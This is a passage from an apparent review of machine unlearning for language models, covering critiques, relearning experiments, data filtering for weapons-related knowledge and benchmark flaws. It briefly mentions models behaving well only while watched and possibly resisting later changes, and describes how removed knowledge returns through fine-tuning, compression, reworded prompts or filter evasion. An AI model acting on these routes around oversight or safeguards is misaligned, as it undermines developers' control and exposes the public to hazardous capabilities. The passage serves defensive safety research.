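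Barez and colleagues also doubt that unlearning can correct a model's values or its corrigibility, meaning its willingness to let people correct it. They think values emerge from everything a model has learned. For example, models trained on human preferences often give needlessly long answers because raters tend to prefer them, and the models didn't learn this from any single document. They are more hopeful about removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as how its developer trains and tests it. Without this knowledge, a model might be less able to behave well only while its developer is watching. They cite experiments showing that models can use such knowledge, but none in which unlearning prevented models from doing so.

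Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance the most viable use of unlearning. Legal critics are less confident. Hutson and colleagues doubt that unlearning alone can fulfil a company's privacy duties, and Grasshoff and colleagues consider effective enforcement of the right to erasure currently infeasible. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Barez and colleagues are ranking privacy above the other uses, not claiming that current methods satisfy the GDPR. They acknowledge that the law treats data as either deleted or not, while technical checks give only probabilities. But they assume that someone can identify the data, and Ingrid's forum posts and wedding photographs show how difficult that can be.

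### Facts and capabilities

The main argument of Barez and colleagues' paper depends on a distinction between knowledge and capabilities. In their usage, knowledge is typically localised, like a single fact. A capability arises when many pieces of knowledge, perhaps from different fields, work together, so it is spread more widely through the parameters. Removing one piece may leave the capability intact, and individually harmless pieces may combine into something dangerous.

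Bogen and colleagues use school chemistry as an example in their discussion of safety. In principle, someone could derive the formulas of toxic molecules from a high-school chemistry curriculum, although no single lesson is dangerous. A developer could remove the whole subject, but the model could then no longer help a student with chemistry homework or explain to a parent why a household product carries a warning label. Chemistry is dual-use knowledge, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful applications. Bogen and colleagues accept that some data is dangerous enough by itself to remove, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but they also note that a formula is not enough to produce a substance.

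Barez and colleagues rank the targets of unlearning by difficulty. Particular training examples are the easiest to remove, followed by general knowledge learned from many examples, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts, and capabilities that depend on general skills such as reasoning. They call removing particular examples "relatively straightforward", but even this may require retraining the model.

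*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the concern about side effects. It reports that standard methods work when the target is isolated, like the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, but that on dual-use subjects they struggle to suppress hazardous answers without damaging closely related harmless knowledge.

There is much less evidence that models rebuild what they have lost. Barez and colleagues cite no experiment in which a model regained a removed capability just by combining harmless knowledge. Wu and colleagues' experiment with an invented family shows that facts that imply a removed fact can survive, but the researchers applied the rules of inference themselves.

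Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data provides an indirect test. A filtered model still learns ordinary science, so if ordinary science were enough, the filter would make little difference. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe such an experiment at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, with the same number of examples. The filter targeted chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. On WMDP questions, where guessing gives 25%, accuracy was 33.7% without the filter and 30.8% with it. The share of above-chance performance that remained was

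$$\frac{30.8-25}{33.7-25} \approx 0.67.$$

The filter removed about a third of the measurable hazardous knowledge, with no significant loss on the harmless tests. The other two-thirds might have come from ordinary science, as Barez and colleagues would expect, or from dangerous documents that the filter missed. The unfiltered model also had little knowledge to begin with, so the result is hard to extend to a leading model.

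*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, found that filtering became more effective as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters. If larger models were better at filling the gaps, it should have become less effective. This counts against the strongest form of the argument, that removal is pointless because the model will work everything out again. Much larger models that can reason at length about a problem might still rebuild the knowledge. The more modest claim, that removal gives no guarantee, holds either way.

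### Testing and relearning

Barez and colleagues present evaluation as the first open problem. They argue that asking a model to reproduce what it was supposed to forget is too easy a test. Evaluators should also check whether the model can reach the same result indirectly, whether its remaining knowledge combines into something harmful, and whether it withstands deliberate attempts to recover the removed knowledge.

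Experiments support much of this. The paper cites several in which supposedly removed knowledge resurfaced under attack or after changes to the model. It also cites Andy Arditi's analysis of RMU, Li and colleagues' method. Arditi found that much of RMU's effect comes from noise that disrupts the model's activations when it detects a hazardous topic. A model can therefore get a low score while still containing the knowledge.

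Routine compression can also undo unlearning. Companies often store each of a model's parameters in only four bits so that it runs on cheaper hardware, and *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) reports that existing unlearning methods fail under this compression. A developer who tests only the full-size model could miss the problem. The paper's finding, like many in this field, comes from multiple-choice questions. Bogen and colleagues point out that such questions don't allow the open-ended reasoning that a user might use to recover forgotten knowledge.

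One evaluation concern is that a model might gradually reconstruct a capability through continued operation. Barez and colleagues suggest this but cite no case of it, so it remains conjecture. A deployed model's parameters do not change just because people use it, so the model would need further training or a memory that carries notes between conversations.

Relearning through further training is the open problem with the strongest evidence. The paper cites several experiments in which a small amount of training, sometimes on harmless and unrelated data, restored hazardous knowledge. The danger is greatest for models that anyone can download, but it also affects models that customers can fine-tune (train further for their own purposes) through a provider's service.

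### Permission for some users and not others

An engineer may need the details of a software vulnerability to fix it, but the same details may be dangerous if a stranger has them. If the developer removes them from the model, both people lose access. Barez and colleagues propose using unlearning to control access according to context, but they don't demonstrate it. The two works they cite are benchmarks, one for judging safety in context and one for measuring excessive refusals.

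Filtering has the same limitation, because it produces one model with one fixed set of abilities. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible solution called GRAM, which the research company AE Studio developed with Anthropic. GRAM adds a separate module, or group of artificial neurons, for each dual-use subject. When the model trains on a virology text, it can use its general knowledge to predict the next word, but only the virology module learns from the text. The developer can later delete that module or leave it in place for a vetted laboratory. With four modules, each on or off, one training run yields $2^4 = 16$ versions of the model.

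In the main experiment, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as effectively as filtering that subject out of the training data, without harming general performance, and the knowledge was about as hard to restore. By contrast, a small amount of training reversed the effects of an unlearning method applied to a finished model. In tests of GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module made a bigger difference in larger models.

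This is encouraging for Barez and colleagues' third level of difficulty, knowledge that is dangerous only in some contexts. But developers have to build the modules in before training, as with SISA's shards, so GRAM cannot help with an existing model. The team measured how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a dangerous task. Anthropic has not used the method in any production model and acknowledges that some capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

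Removing knowledge may also weaken the model's own safety behaviour. A coding assistant that no longer understands a type of vulnerability might write programs that contain it, or fail to recognise a request to exploit it. The worry is plausible, but Barez and colleagues describe no test of an unlearned model, and cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues only for the general dilemma. A separate filter could still recognise the dangerous request, but it would not stop the assistant from writing insecure code by mistake.

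### Repeated unlearning and conflicts between safeguards

Each round of unlearning tends to damage the model a little, and the next round starts from the damaged version. If each round reduced the remaining performance by 1%, fifty rounds would leave about 61% of the original. The 1% is only an illustration, because Barez and colleagues cite research on sequences of changes to a model but don't give a rate of decline. Combining requests into fewer rounds would reduce the damage.

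This problem may be worse for privacy, which Barez and colleagues consider the most viable use of unlearning, because thousands of people can request removals at times the company does not choose. A safety team decides when to remove a subject, but it may still need several rounds, since Barez and colleagues expect developers to keep discovering new ways a harmful capability can appear.

Their claims about conflicts between safety measures are the most speculative part of the paper. They suggest that a model that has unlearned weapons knowledge may find alternative routes that are harder to detect, that repeated unlearning and retraining may make a model resist later changes, and that combining several safety techniques may reduce performance more than expected. They cite no experiment that shows any of these effects. The closest evidence is a study by Lo and colleagues, which they also use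 in the discussion of relearning. Yet they call the first suggestion an "observation", though it is still a hypothesis, and draw a lesson from it about how finely developers should target removal. Researchers could test it by comparing the routes a model proposes before and after unlearning.

### What the user knows and does

Barez and colleagues focus mostly on what remains in the model. Bogen and colleagues add that harm also depends on the person using it. Suppose a user already has instructions for making a toxic substance but doesn't fully understand them. A model could help by explaining the difficult parts, or by supplying one missing detail that is harmless on its own. Removing the instructions from the model would not prevent either kind of help.

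Removing the same information from a model could stop a novice but barely slow an expert, because a novice needs almost everything while an expert may need only one obscure detail. Companies' safety policies partly reflect this difference. Bogen and colleagues cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which considered both whether a model could help an expert develop a new threat and whether it could help someone with only basic training create a known one.

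A model that proposes molecules for new medicines cannot establish which of them are safe for people, because that takes laboratory experiments and human trials. Bogen and colleagues conclude that safety is not a property of the model alone. This is mildly reassuring, because a malicious user with a formula still has to obtain materials and make the substance, and governments and suppliers can intervene at those stages.

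As with in-context reintroduction, a search engine might supply the missing detail just as well. Bogen and colleagues deliberately leave open how much the model adds.

### A partial reduction as one layer of defence

Partial unlearning can still be useful. Suppose a novice needs correct answers to ten separate questions and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. If the model is right 90% of the time, the chance of ten correct answers is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. If unlearning lowers its accuracy to 70%, the chance falls to about 3%. For a user who needs only one answer, the chance falls from 90% to 70%. Partial unlearning therefore protects best against people who depend on the model for many steps. It protects less if they can check answers elsewhere or try again.

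Other safeguards can add to the effect of unlearning. If a filter misses 5% of dangerous requests and the model behind it can usefully answer only 30% of those, 1.5% of requests succeed. This calculation assumes that the two failures are independent, which may be too optimistic. A user who describes a forbidden subject in harmless terms might both get past the filter and supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. Someone who downloads the model's parameters can also run it without the filter.

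Neither group of critics rejects this defence. Barez and colleagues conclude that unlearning should be one component of a broader safety framework, and Bogen and colleagues call it one approach in a toolkit. They object to relying on it alone. To decide whether the extra protection justifies the damage to legitimate work, a developer still needs a realistic estimate of both. O'Brien and colleagues make a similar case for data filtering, which they found works well alongside safeguards added after training.

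### What developers report doing

Developers' published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe data filtering, refusals and monitoring much more than unlearning. Chen and colleagues say they chose filtering because existing unlearning methods can have trouble removing harmful content without impairing a model's other abilities.

Filtering also requires a definition of harmful content, and the researchers had trouble getting theirs right. They tried six kinds of classifier and scored all but one on documents that a language model had written for the test. A large model with written instructions scored best, but it was too expensive to run on all the training data, so they used it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. A model trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the CBRN questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real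 documents differ too much from the artificial ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt. The smaller classifier, trained on labelled examples, worked better alone.

OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the models it released for anyone to download in August 2025. OpenAI says the filter focused on hazardous biosecurity knowledge and was first built for an earlier model, GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the company also cut several biology datasets by about half. OpenAI then imitated an attacker by training the larger model to be as dangerous as possible. According to the *gpt-oss model card*, even this version did not reach the company's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. The test covered the finished model, so it does not show how much the filtering contributed.

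Outsiders often can't tell what a developer has filtered. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), the AI researcher Stella Biderman called the large companies "incredibly secretive" about how they prepare their training data. She attributed the secrecy to competition and worries about copyright.

Meta says its protections for Muse Spark, the model that powers its assistant, begin with filtering the training data. Even so, Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (April 2026) rated the model as likely "high risk" in chemistry and biology before further safeguards. Those safeguards include refusals, measures to deter persistent misuse, and monitoring of users' behaviour over time. The deployed assistant refused 98% of the harmful requests in BioTIER, a set of 501 biosecurity prompts. Because some of the blocked knowledge has legitimate uses, Meta is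 considering special access for researchers.

Meta's updated model very probably still has the knowledge that WMDP tests. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives its scores as 89.0% on the benchmark's biology questions and 87.0% on the chemistry questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 85% and 91%. Li and colleagues had hoped that unlearning would push such scores towards 25%. Meta does not disclose all its safeguards, so it may have tried unlearning without removing this knowledge.

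Developers have improved refusals without removing dangerous knowledge from their models. On StrongREJECT v2, a test of jailbreaks for disallowed content in general, attacks succeeded 25.2% of the time against the first Muse Spark and 0.5% against version 1.1. This weakens the case for unlearning in a model that stays on its provider's servers, although a fixed test cannot cover every new attack.

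Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as configurations of the same model. Fable, which is for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic (2026) took the same approach with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 earlier in the year. This approach lets the company give different users different permissions without training two models. But if someone stole the parameters, any safeguards outside them would offer no protection.

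## Experiments on whether removed knowledge comes back

The critical papers make mostly conceptual arguments and cite other people's experiments on relearning, in which further training brings back removed knowledge. The papers' case depends on whether those experiments can distinguish removing knowledge from suppressing it.

### Training on some facts and testing others

The obvious test is to train the unlearned model on the removed facts and see how quickly it learns them, but the result is hard to interpret because the training supplies the answers. If the model answers correctly after 200 examples, it may have kept the knowledge all along or learned it from those examples.

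Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided reteaching the model the facts they tested. They made a model unlearn a set of facts, trained it on four-fifths of them, and tested it only on the remaining fifth. They chose facts with little connection to each other, so that learning the year of one event would not help the model work out the year of another. If the model could again answer correctly about the held-out facts, that information must still have been in its parameters.

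They define complete removal using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U$ the unlearning method. Removal is complete when

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0.$$

The World Health Organization, for example, was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, training would have produced slightly different parameters. If the fact has been completely removed, nobody can tell from the parameters which year was in the training data. This definition of removal applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, since general knowledge is enough to rule out a year such as 1500.

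The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on other material. The model had learned most of the facts in its original training, including the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions chosen to overlap as little as possible. Deeb and Roger limited each method's strength so that accuracy fell by no more than 5% on material the model was supposed to keep.

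They then calculated a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after the extra training, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same training. For facts from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. For example, if the original model scored 80%, the unlearned one would score at least 70%. Guessing would give 25%, a recovery rate of about 31%. The margin of error on each accuracy was at most 5.5 points, so chance cannot explain the result.

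Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on other material fell to 25%, the extra training recovered most of the held-out years.

The exception was a set of random birth years for invented people, which Deeb and Roger taught the model in a separate round of training just before unlearning. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate with the other two methods was below 35%. A model that had never been trained on the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same extra training, so hardly anything had come back with those two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that a late round of training makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind, but the result is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach a model invented facts before making it unlearn them. A method may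 look more thorough on these benchmarks than it would on knowledge from the original training.

A high recovery rate shows that a method only hid the facts, but a low one does not prove that it removed them, because training on some facts might not reveal others hidden in different parts of the model. To check how serious this weakness was, Deeb and Roger taught a model the birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half, so the model certainly still contained the years. Its accuracy fell to 35% on the years it was supposed to forget and stayed at 82% on those it was supposed to keep. Extra training raised accuracy on the forgotten years back to 83%, so the test detected the hidden information.

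The test needs separate facts, so it cannot show whether a model has lost a skill such as programming. This is a serious limitation for AI safety, because Barez and colleagues worry more about capabilities than about single facts. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may not require complete removal. If a provider keeps the parameters on its own servers and does not let customers train the model, it may be enough to make the knowledge very hard to reach.

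### Ordinary changes that undo unlearning

Removed knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. One cause is routine compression, which often leaves only four bits per parameter. Yoon and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which compression revealed information supposedly removed from a model.

Rounding is a plausible explanation for why removed knowledge returns after compression. Four bits can represent only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a parameter from 0.32 to 0.34. Both numbers round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. If unlearning had moved the parameter to 0.36, it would round to 0.4 and the change would survive. Methods that alter parameters only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, are therefore the most likely to have their changes erased.

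Further training on harmless text can have a similar effect. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which, like RMU, disrupts a model's activations on harmful text. When they trained the protected model on Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working. A company that downloads such a model and trains it on its own documents could unknowingly remove the protection.

More recent studies have found similar results. Yoon and colleagues cite 2026 studies in which researchers uncovered supposedly forgotten information by training a model a little more or by inspecting its internal representations. They also cite several studies in which reworded or adversarial prompts recovered it.

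### Poisoned data and near-copies

Researchers can also test unlearning by planting bad examples in the training data, because they then know what effect to look for afterwards. Pawelczyk and colleagues reported failures in such tests, and *MUBox* (2025), a framework for comparing unlearning methods, found that the success of unlearning depends heavily on the attack.

The MUBox tests used ResNet18, an image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In one attack, the researchers mislabeled 2,500 or 5,000 images. One unlearning method, PGU, kept the classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 images but not when unlearning 5,000. The other attack was a backdoor triggered by a small patch on some of the images.

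The tests covered only cases where the model's owner had already identified the poisoned images, and identifying them is often the hardest part in practice. Restoring accuracy is also easier than removing the images' influence. A classifier may label photographs correctly again even though its parameters still differ from those of a model never trained on the poisoned images.

Near-copies of the removed data cause another problem that full retraining does not solve. In *Forgetting Similar Samples*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made several altered versions of each target image, using images of handwritten digits, clothes and everyday objects. They trained small models with and without these versions in the data. Then they deleted only the target, retrained from scratch, and used a technique that reconstructs training images from a model's parameters.

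After retraining, the reconstructions no longer resembled the target without the altered versions, but were still very similar to it with them. The digit experiment had only three targets, so it shows the effect is possible but not how common it is.

Xu and colleagues also tested eight unlearning methods on language models of about one to three billion parameters, but did not retrain these models because of the cost. The dataset included 50 paraphrases of each target question and answer. After a model had unlearned a target, the researchers asked it the paraphrased questions and measured how much its answers overlapped with the correct ones. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were usually lower than before unlearning but higher than before the model had learned the material. The one exception was a method that damaged the model so badly that it lost the ability to answer the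 questions.

Their explanation again uses mutual information. Let $x_i$ be the target, $x_j$ a near-copy and $M$ the model. They write

$$I(x_j; M \mid x_i) < I(x_j; M).$$

A near-copy gives the model less new information once the model has learned from the target, because the two contain much of the same information. The proof subtracts the shared information from the total and assumes that the shared part is greater than zero. That assumption is reasonable for a near-copy, but the inequality mostly restates it.

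Xu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods, and even retraining, often fail the original definition of unlearning. That conclusion is too strong, because the usual definition takes the retrained model as its standard, so retraining cannot fail it. The experiment shows what happens when the forget set is incomplete. A company that deletes Ingrid's photograph but keeps five edited versions of it should have deleted those too. But if the five are similar photographs of other people, the company may have every right to keep them, even if the model can still produce a face rather like hers.

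They tested enlarging the forget set as a remedy. When they removed a target together with its five near-copies, the reconstruction no longer resembled the target, and accuracy on the clothing images was only 0.5% lower than after removing the target alone. For language models, they removed paraphrases along with the target and added random noise to the model's internal representations during unlearning. Scores on similar questions returned almost to their level before the model learned the material.

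These results are encouraging, but the researchers had made the near-copies themselves and knew how many there were. A company searching a billion web images would not know how many there were, and it would also have to decide how similar an image must be to count as a near-copy. Scharrenberg and Sun had the same difficulty deciding what counts as similar when they tried to measure what remained of a book after the exact copies were gone.

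### Same answers, different parameters

An unlearned model that behaves exactly like the retrained reference on every test might still relearn the removed knowledge faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

Researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) each of English and Korean. They trained another model of the same design only on the English, to represent perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model on text in both languages, until their outputs hardly differed. The bilingual model now behaved as if it had unlearned Korean almost perfectly.

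The researchers then trained the formerly bilingual model and the English-only model on Korean for 500 steps. The formerly bilingual model regained the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third model, which had started from random parameters and learned only by imitating the English-only model, was about as slow as the English-only model. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where they kept addition and subtraction but removed multiplication and division.

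This is strong evidence for Bogen and colleagues' warning against judging what a model contains by its outputs. It also matters for definitions of approximate unlearning that compare only behaviour, because a model can behave very much like the retrained reference and still recover the removed knowledge much faster.

The experiment also suggested a remedy. Training one model to imitate another's outputs is called distillation, and companies already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model and then distilled it into a new one that started from random parameters. They tried this with RMU, gradient difference, and MaxEnt, which makes the model as uncertain as possible about the forget set. The new models resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models they imitated, and in some cases almost as well as a model that had never trained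 on the unwanted material.

The result depends on how well the initial unlearning works. In the arithmetic test, the model treated with MaxEnt answered 80% of the addition and subtraction problems correctly, which it was supposed to keep solving, and only 1.3% of the multiplication and division problems. The model treated with RMU answered 62% and 6.8% correctly, and the model distilled from it was less resistant to relearning than the one distilled from the MaxEnt model.

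Starting again from random parameters is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model instead of replacing it, and then repairs the damage through distillation. The damaged parameters are

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the model after ordinary unlearning, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets the overall amount of damage. With $\alpha = 0.6$, each parameter shrinks to 40% of its value and receives some noise. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at 1, nothing of the old model remains. More damage made the removal more durable but also made the repair more expensive.

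UNDO's results were weaker in a more realistic test, in which Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and measured the model's scores on WMDP. The method made the hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the model scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. They suspect that they did not repair the model for long enough, because they used text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data.

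Another possible reason is that the languages were easier to separate. English text rarely depends on knowledge of Korean, but hazardous biology depends heavily on ordinary biology. The early experiments show that durable removal is possible after training, but it may work less well on dual-use knowledge.

### Leaving the material out from the start

O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data instead of removing knowledge afterwards. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their filter searched for 6,178 technical terms associated with hazardous biology. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small language model checked the flagged documents during the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless.

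O'Brien and colleagues also found a flaw in WMDP, the usual benchmark. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46% on the biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. Three language models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly when shown only the options. A WMDP score well above 25% may therefore reflect some guessing from the options as well as knowledge. The researchers removed the 405 questions and also tested the models in a format that does not list the options, so that a model could not compare them.

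The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing gives 25% in both biology tests.

| Training data | Biology, easily guessed questions removed | Biology, options not listed | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 |
| Strict filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 |
| Milder filter in the final phase | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 |

Filtering reduced the models' hazardous knowledge to about the level of guessing when the test did not include answer options. The models kept some ability on the multiple-choice test, perhaps because they could still rule out unlikely answers. The milder filter had almost no effect on MMLU scores.

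The difference in durability was larger. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject. According to O'Brien and colleagues, safeguards added after training had withstood less than a tenth as much. Training on Wikipedia articles broke the circuit-breaking safeguard but did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge.

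Together with the distillation experiments, this suggests that easy relearning is a weakness of current methods for altering a finished model and is not unavoidable. But even a model that never saw the material can learn it, and Lee and colleagues' English-only model also learned some Korean when they trained it on Korean text. Durable removal takes away the head start that leftover knowledge would give an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not very many, and that someone able to train a model for 100 steps could probably continue for thousands. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power.

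Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined another project's models, which were trained on data with toxic text removed, and found that they did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to comply with harmful requests does not require such specific knowledge. This is consistent with Barez and colleagues' doubts about using unlearning to correct a model's values.

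The researchers tried to strengthen the filter by adding documents with false information about the hazardous subjects, expecting the models to learn wrong answers. Instead, this often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents still taught the models enough about biology to guess better.

The models in these tests were much weaker than current commercial ones. The unfiltered model scored about 53% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 89.0% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. O'Brien and colleagues left out the usual separate round of training in following instructions, although the final training phase included some instruction-following text. None of the models could process images. A much more capable model might infer more of the missing knowledge.

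### Information supplied in the prompt

Models trained on filtered data can still use the missing information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then asked filtered models the questions with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models answered well when the abstract was included. This supports Shumailov and colleagues' claim that a prompt can reintroduce knowledge even after it has been perfectly removed from a model.

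The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone who had the abstract, so the experiment does not show that a filtered model could combine information from many papers into something dangerous.

Circuit breaking had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to filtering. It stopped models from answering even when the prompt contained the answer, much as RMU did in Peng and colleagues' experiments. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either did alone, but no safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood further training combined with a passage supplied in the prompt. Better removal could prevent much of the relearning and still leave models able to use the removed knowledge when a prompt supplies it.

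Tests also have to cover agents, which use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. The benchmark *K-Bench* (2026) evaluates thirteen unlearning methods in this setting. It criticises methods that change a model's parameters for assuming that a separate set of questions and answers is enough to detect leftover knowledge. An agent could also reveal this knowledge in a search query or a line of code.

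Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so tests for removed knowledge can check that working too. Some unlearning methods filter this written reasoning as the model produces it. K-Bench classes them with methods that leave the parameters unchanged, and warns that such methods may suppress what users see without affecting the underlying knowledge. The relearning experiments by Deeb and Roger, Lee and colleagues, and O'Brien and colleagues all used models without extended reasoning. They therefore do not show whether a reasoning model could use its remaining knowledge to reconstruct a fact that had actually been removed from its parameters.

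### What durable removal costs

The durable methods need far more compute than suppression, which took about one GPU-hour in Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter experiment. How much they need depends mostly on when the developer decides to use them.

Filtering adds little computation for a developer who has not yet trained the model. O'Brien and colleagues calculate that their most compute-intensive filter added 0.83% to the number of operations needed for training. This may understate the practical burden, because their filtering run occupied 80 GPUs for about a day and a half, or roughly 2,900 GPU-hours. That is more than a sixth of the approximately 15,600 GPU-hours it took to train one model. Much of the filtering was simple keyword matching, which runs on ordinary processors.

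For a developer with a finished model, filtering means repeating the entire training run. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the computing power. Lee and colleagues did not test a model the size of O'Brien and colleagues', but if the same ratio held, UNDO would take between 9,400 and 12,500 GPU-hours on it. The computing power needed for training grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so training a model ten times as large on ten times as much text would take about a hundred times as much. UNDO would then need around a million GPU-hours.

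That is a modest saving for a technique originally meant to avoid retraining. But UNDO also requires the developer to label only about 0.01% of the training data as wanted or unwanted, while filtering requires checking all of it. It also adds little extra work for a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one, since the company only has to unlearn the material in the large model first. The original large model would still contain the knowledge, so the company would have to keep its parameters secure.

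## The argument that the word unlearning is misused

The relearning experiments showed that a model can stop answering questions about a subject and still contain the knowledge. Many researchers call this result unlearning. Yoon and colleagues want to keep the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a listed forget set, with a model retrained without that set as the standard. They think other kinds of forgetting are often worthwhile but need different names and tests.

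The argument begins with requests that have no definite meaning. If a developer promises to make a model forget Stephen King, this could mean forgetting his life, his novels, quotations from them or discussion of the films. If a model has to forget that Paris is the capital of France, it is unclear whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital. Nobody can settle these questions from the training data, so somebody has to adopt a policy. A request to remove the influence of forty particular documents is different, because the answer depends on what a model trained without them would do.

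Yoon and colleagues describe five other practices now called unlearning, and acknowledge that these practices overlap. The last column of the table below gives an invented example of each.

| Practice | What the developer changes | What happens when a user asks where an author was born |
|---|---|---|
| Output suppression | The probability of particular answers | The model names some other place |
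| Representation obfuscation | The model's internal activations or its confidence | The answer is vague or garbled |
| Knowledge editing | What the model associates with the author | The model names a substitute that the developer chose |
| Refusal | The model's willingness to answer | The model says it doesn't know |
| Inference-time intervention | The prompt, the filters or the way the system picks words | The system blocks or alters the answer, and the parameters stay the same |

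None of the five guarantees a model like the retrained reference.

### When the lowest score is not the best

The word researchers choose affects how they measure success. In most tests, they question the model about the forget set and count wrong answers as forgetting. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this can favour the wrong model.

| Model | Correct answers on the forget set | Distance from the retrained reference |
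|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 55 points |
| Retrained reference | 35% | 0 points |
| Model that refuses every question | 0% | 35 points |
| Model after careful adjustment | 40% | 5 points |

The model that refuses to answer gets the best forget score. But the reference model, retrained without the data to be forgotten, still answers 35% of the questions correctly, by guessing or by drawing on other documents. The model that scores 40% is therefore much closer to the reference than the one that refuses.

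Matching the reference model's accuracy is not enough either. On a test of 100 questions, two models could each answer 35 correctly but have no correct answers in common, so they would differ on 70 questions. Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the probabilities the two models assign to answers, and how both respond to paraphrases and attacks.

They apply this standard to four popular benchmarks. TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, comes closest to meeting it. Its designers compute the probability each model assigns to the correct answer relative to incorrect ones, then test statistically whether this ratio is distributed similarly for the unlearned and retrained models. Some later papers use TOFU's questions but leave out the retrained model and only count failures to reproduce the answers.

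MUSE, which uses news articles and books, has six criteria and also includes a retrained model. It judges privacy by comparing how easily an attacker can detect the forget set in the unlearned model and in the retrained one. When it measures memorised passages and facts, however, it treats less overlap with the correct text as better, whatever the retrained model would have written.

RWKU contains questions about real celebrities and attacks designed to extract the answers. It has no retrained model for comparison, so Yoon and colleagues consider it a test of how robustly a method suppresses knowledge. WMDP, the benchmark on hazardous knowledge, doesn't identify a part of the training data to remove, and in their view it measures how well a method suppresses a capability.

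This reading is fair, but it is no reason to stop using WMDP. Li and colleagues wanted a model that could not help someone build a weapon, and a low score serves that purpose even if a retrained model would have scored higher. The refusing model in the example might be what a safety team wants, if its refusals withstand attacks.

### Tests that a keyword filter can pass

*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier made a similar complaint and backed it with experiments. It examined 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public list. In 82% of them, researchers judged success with one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still answer. The benchmarks TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of the papers.

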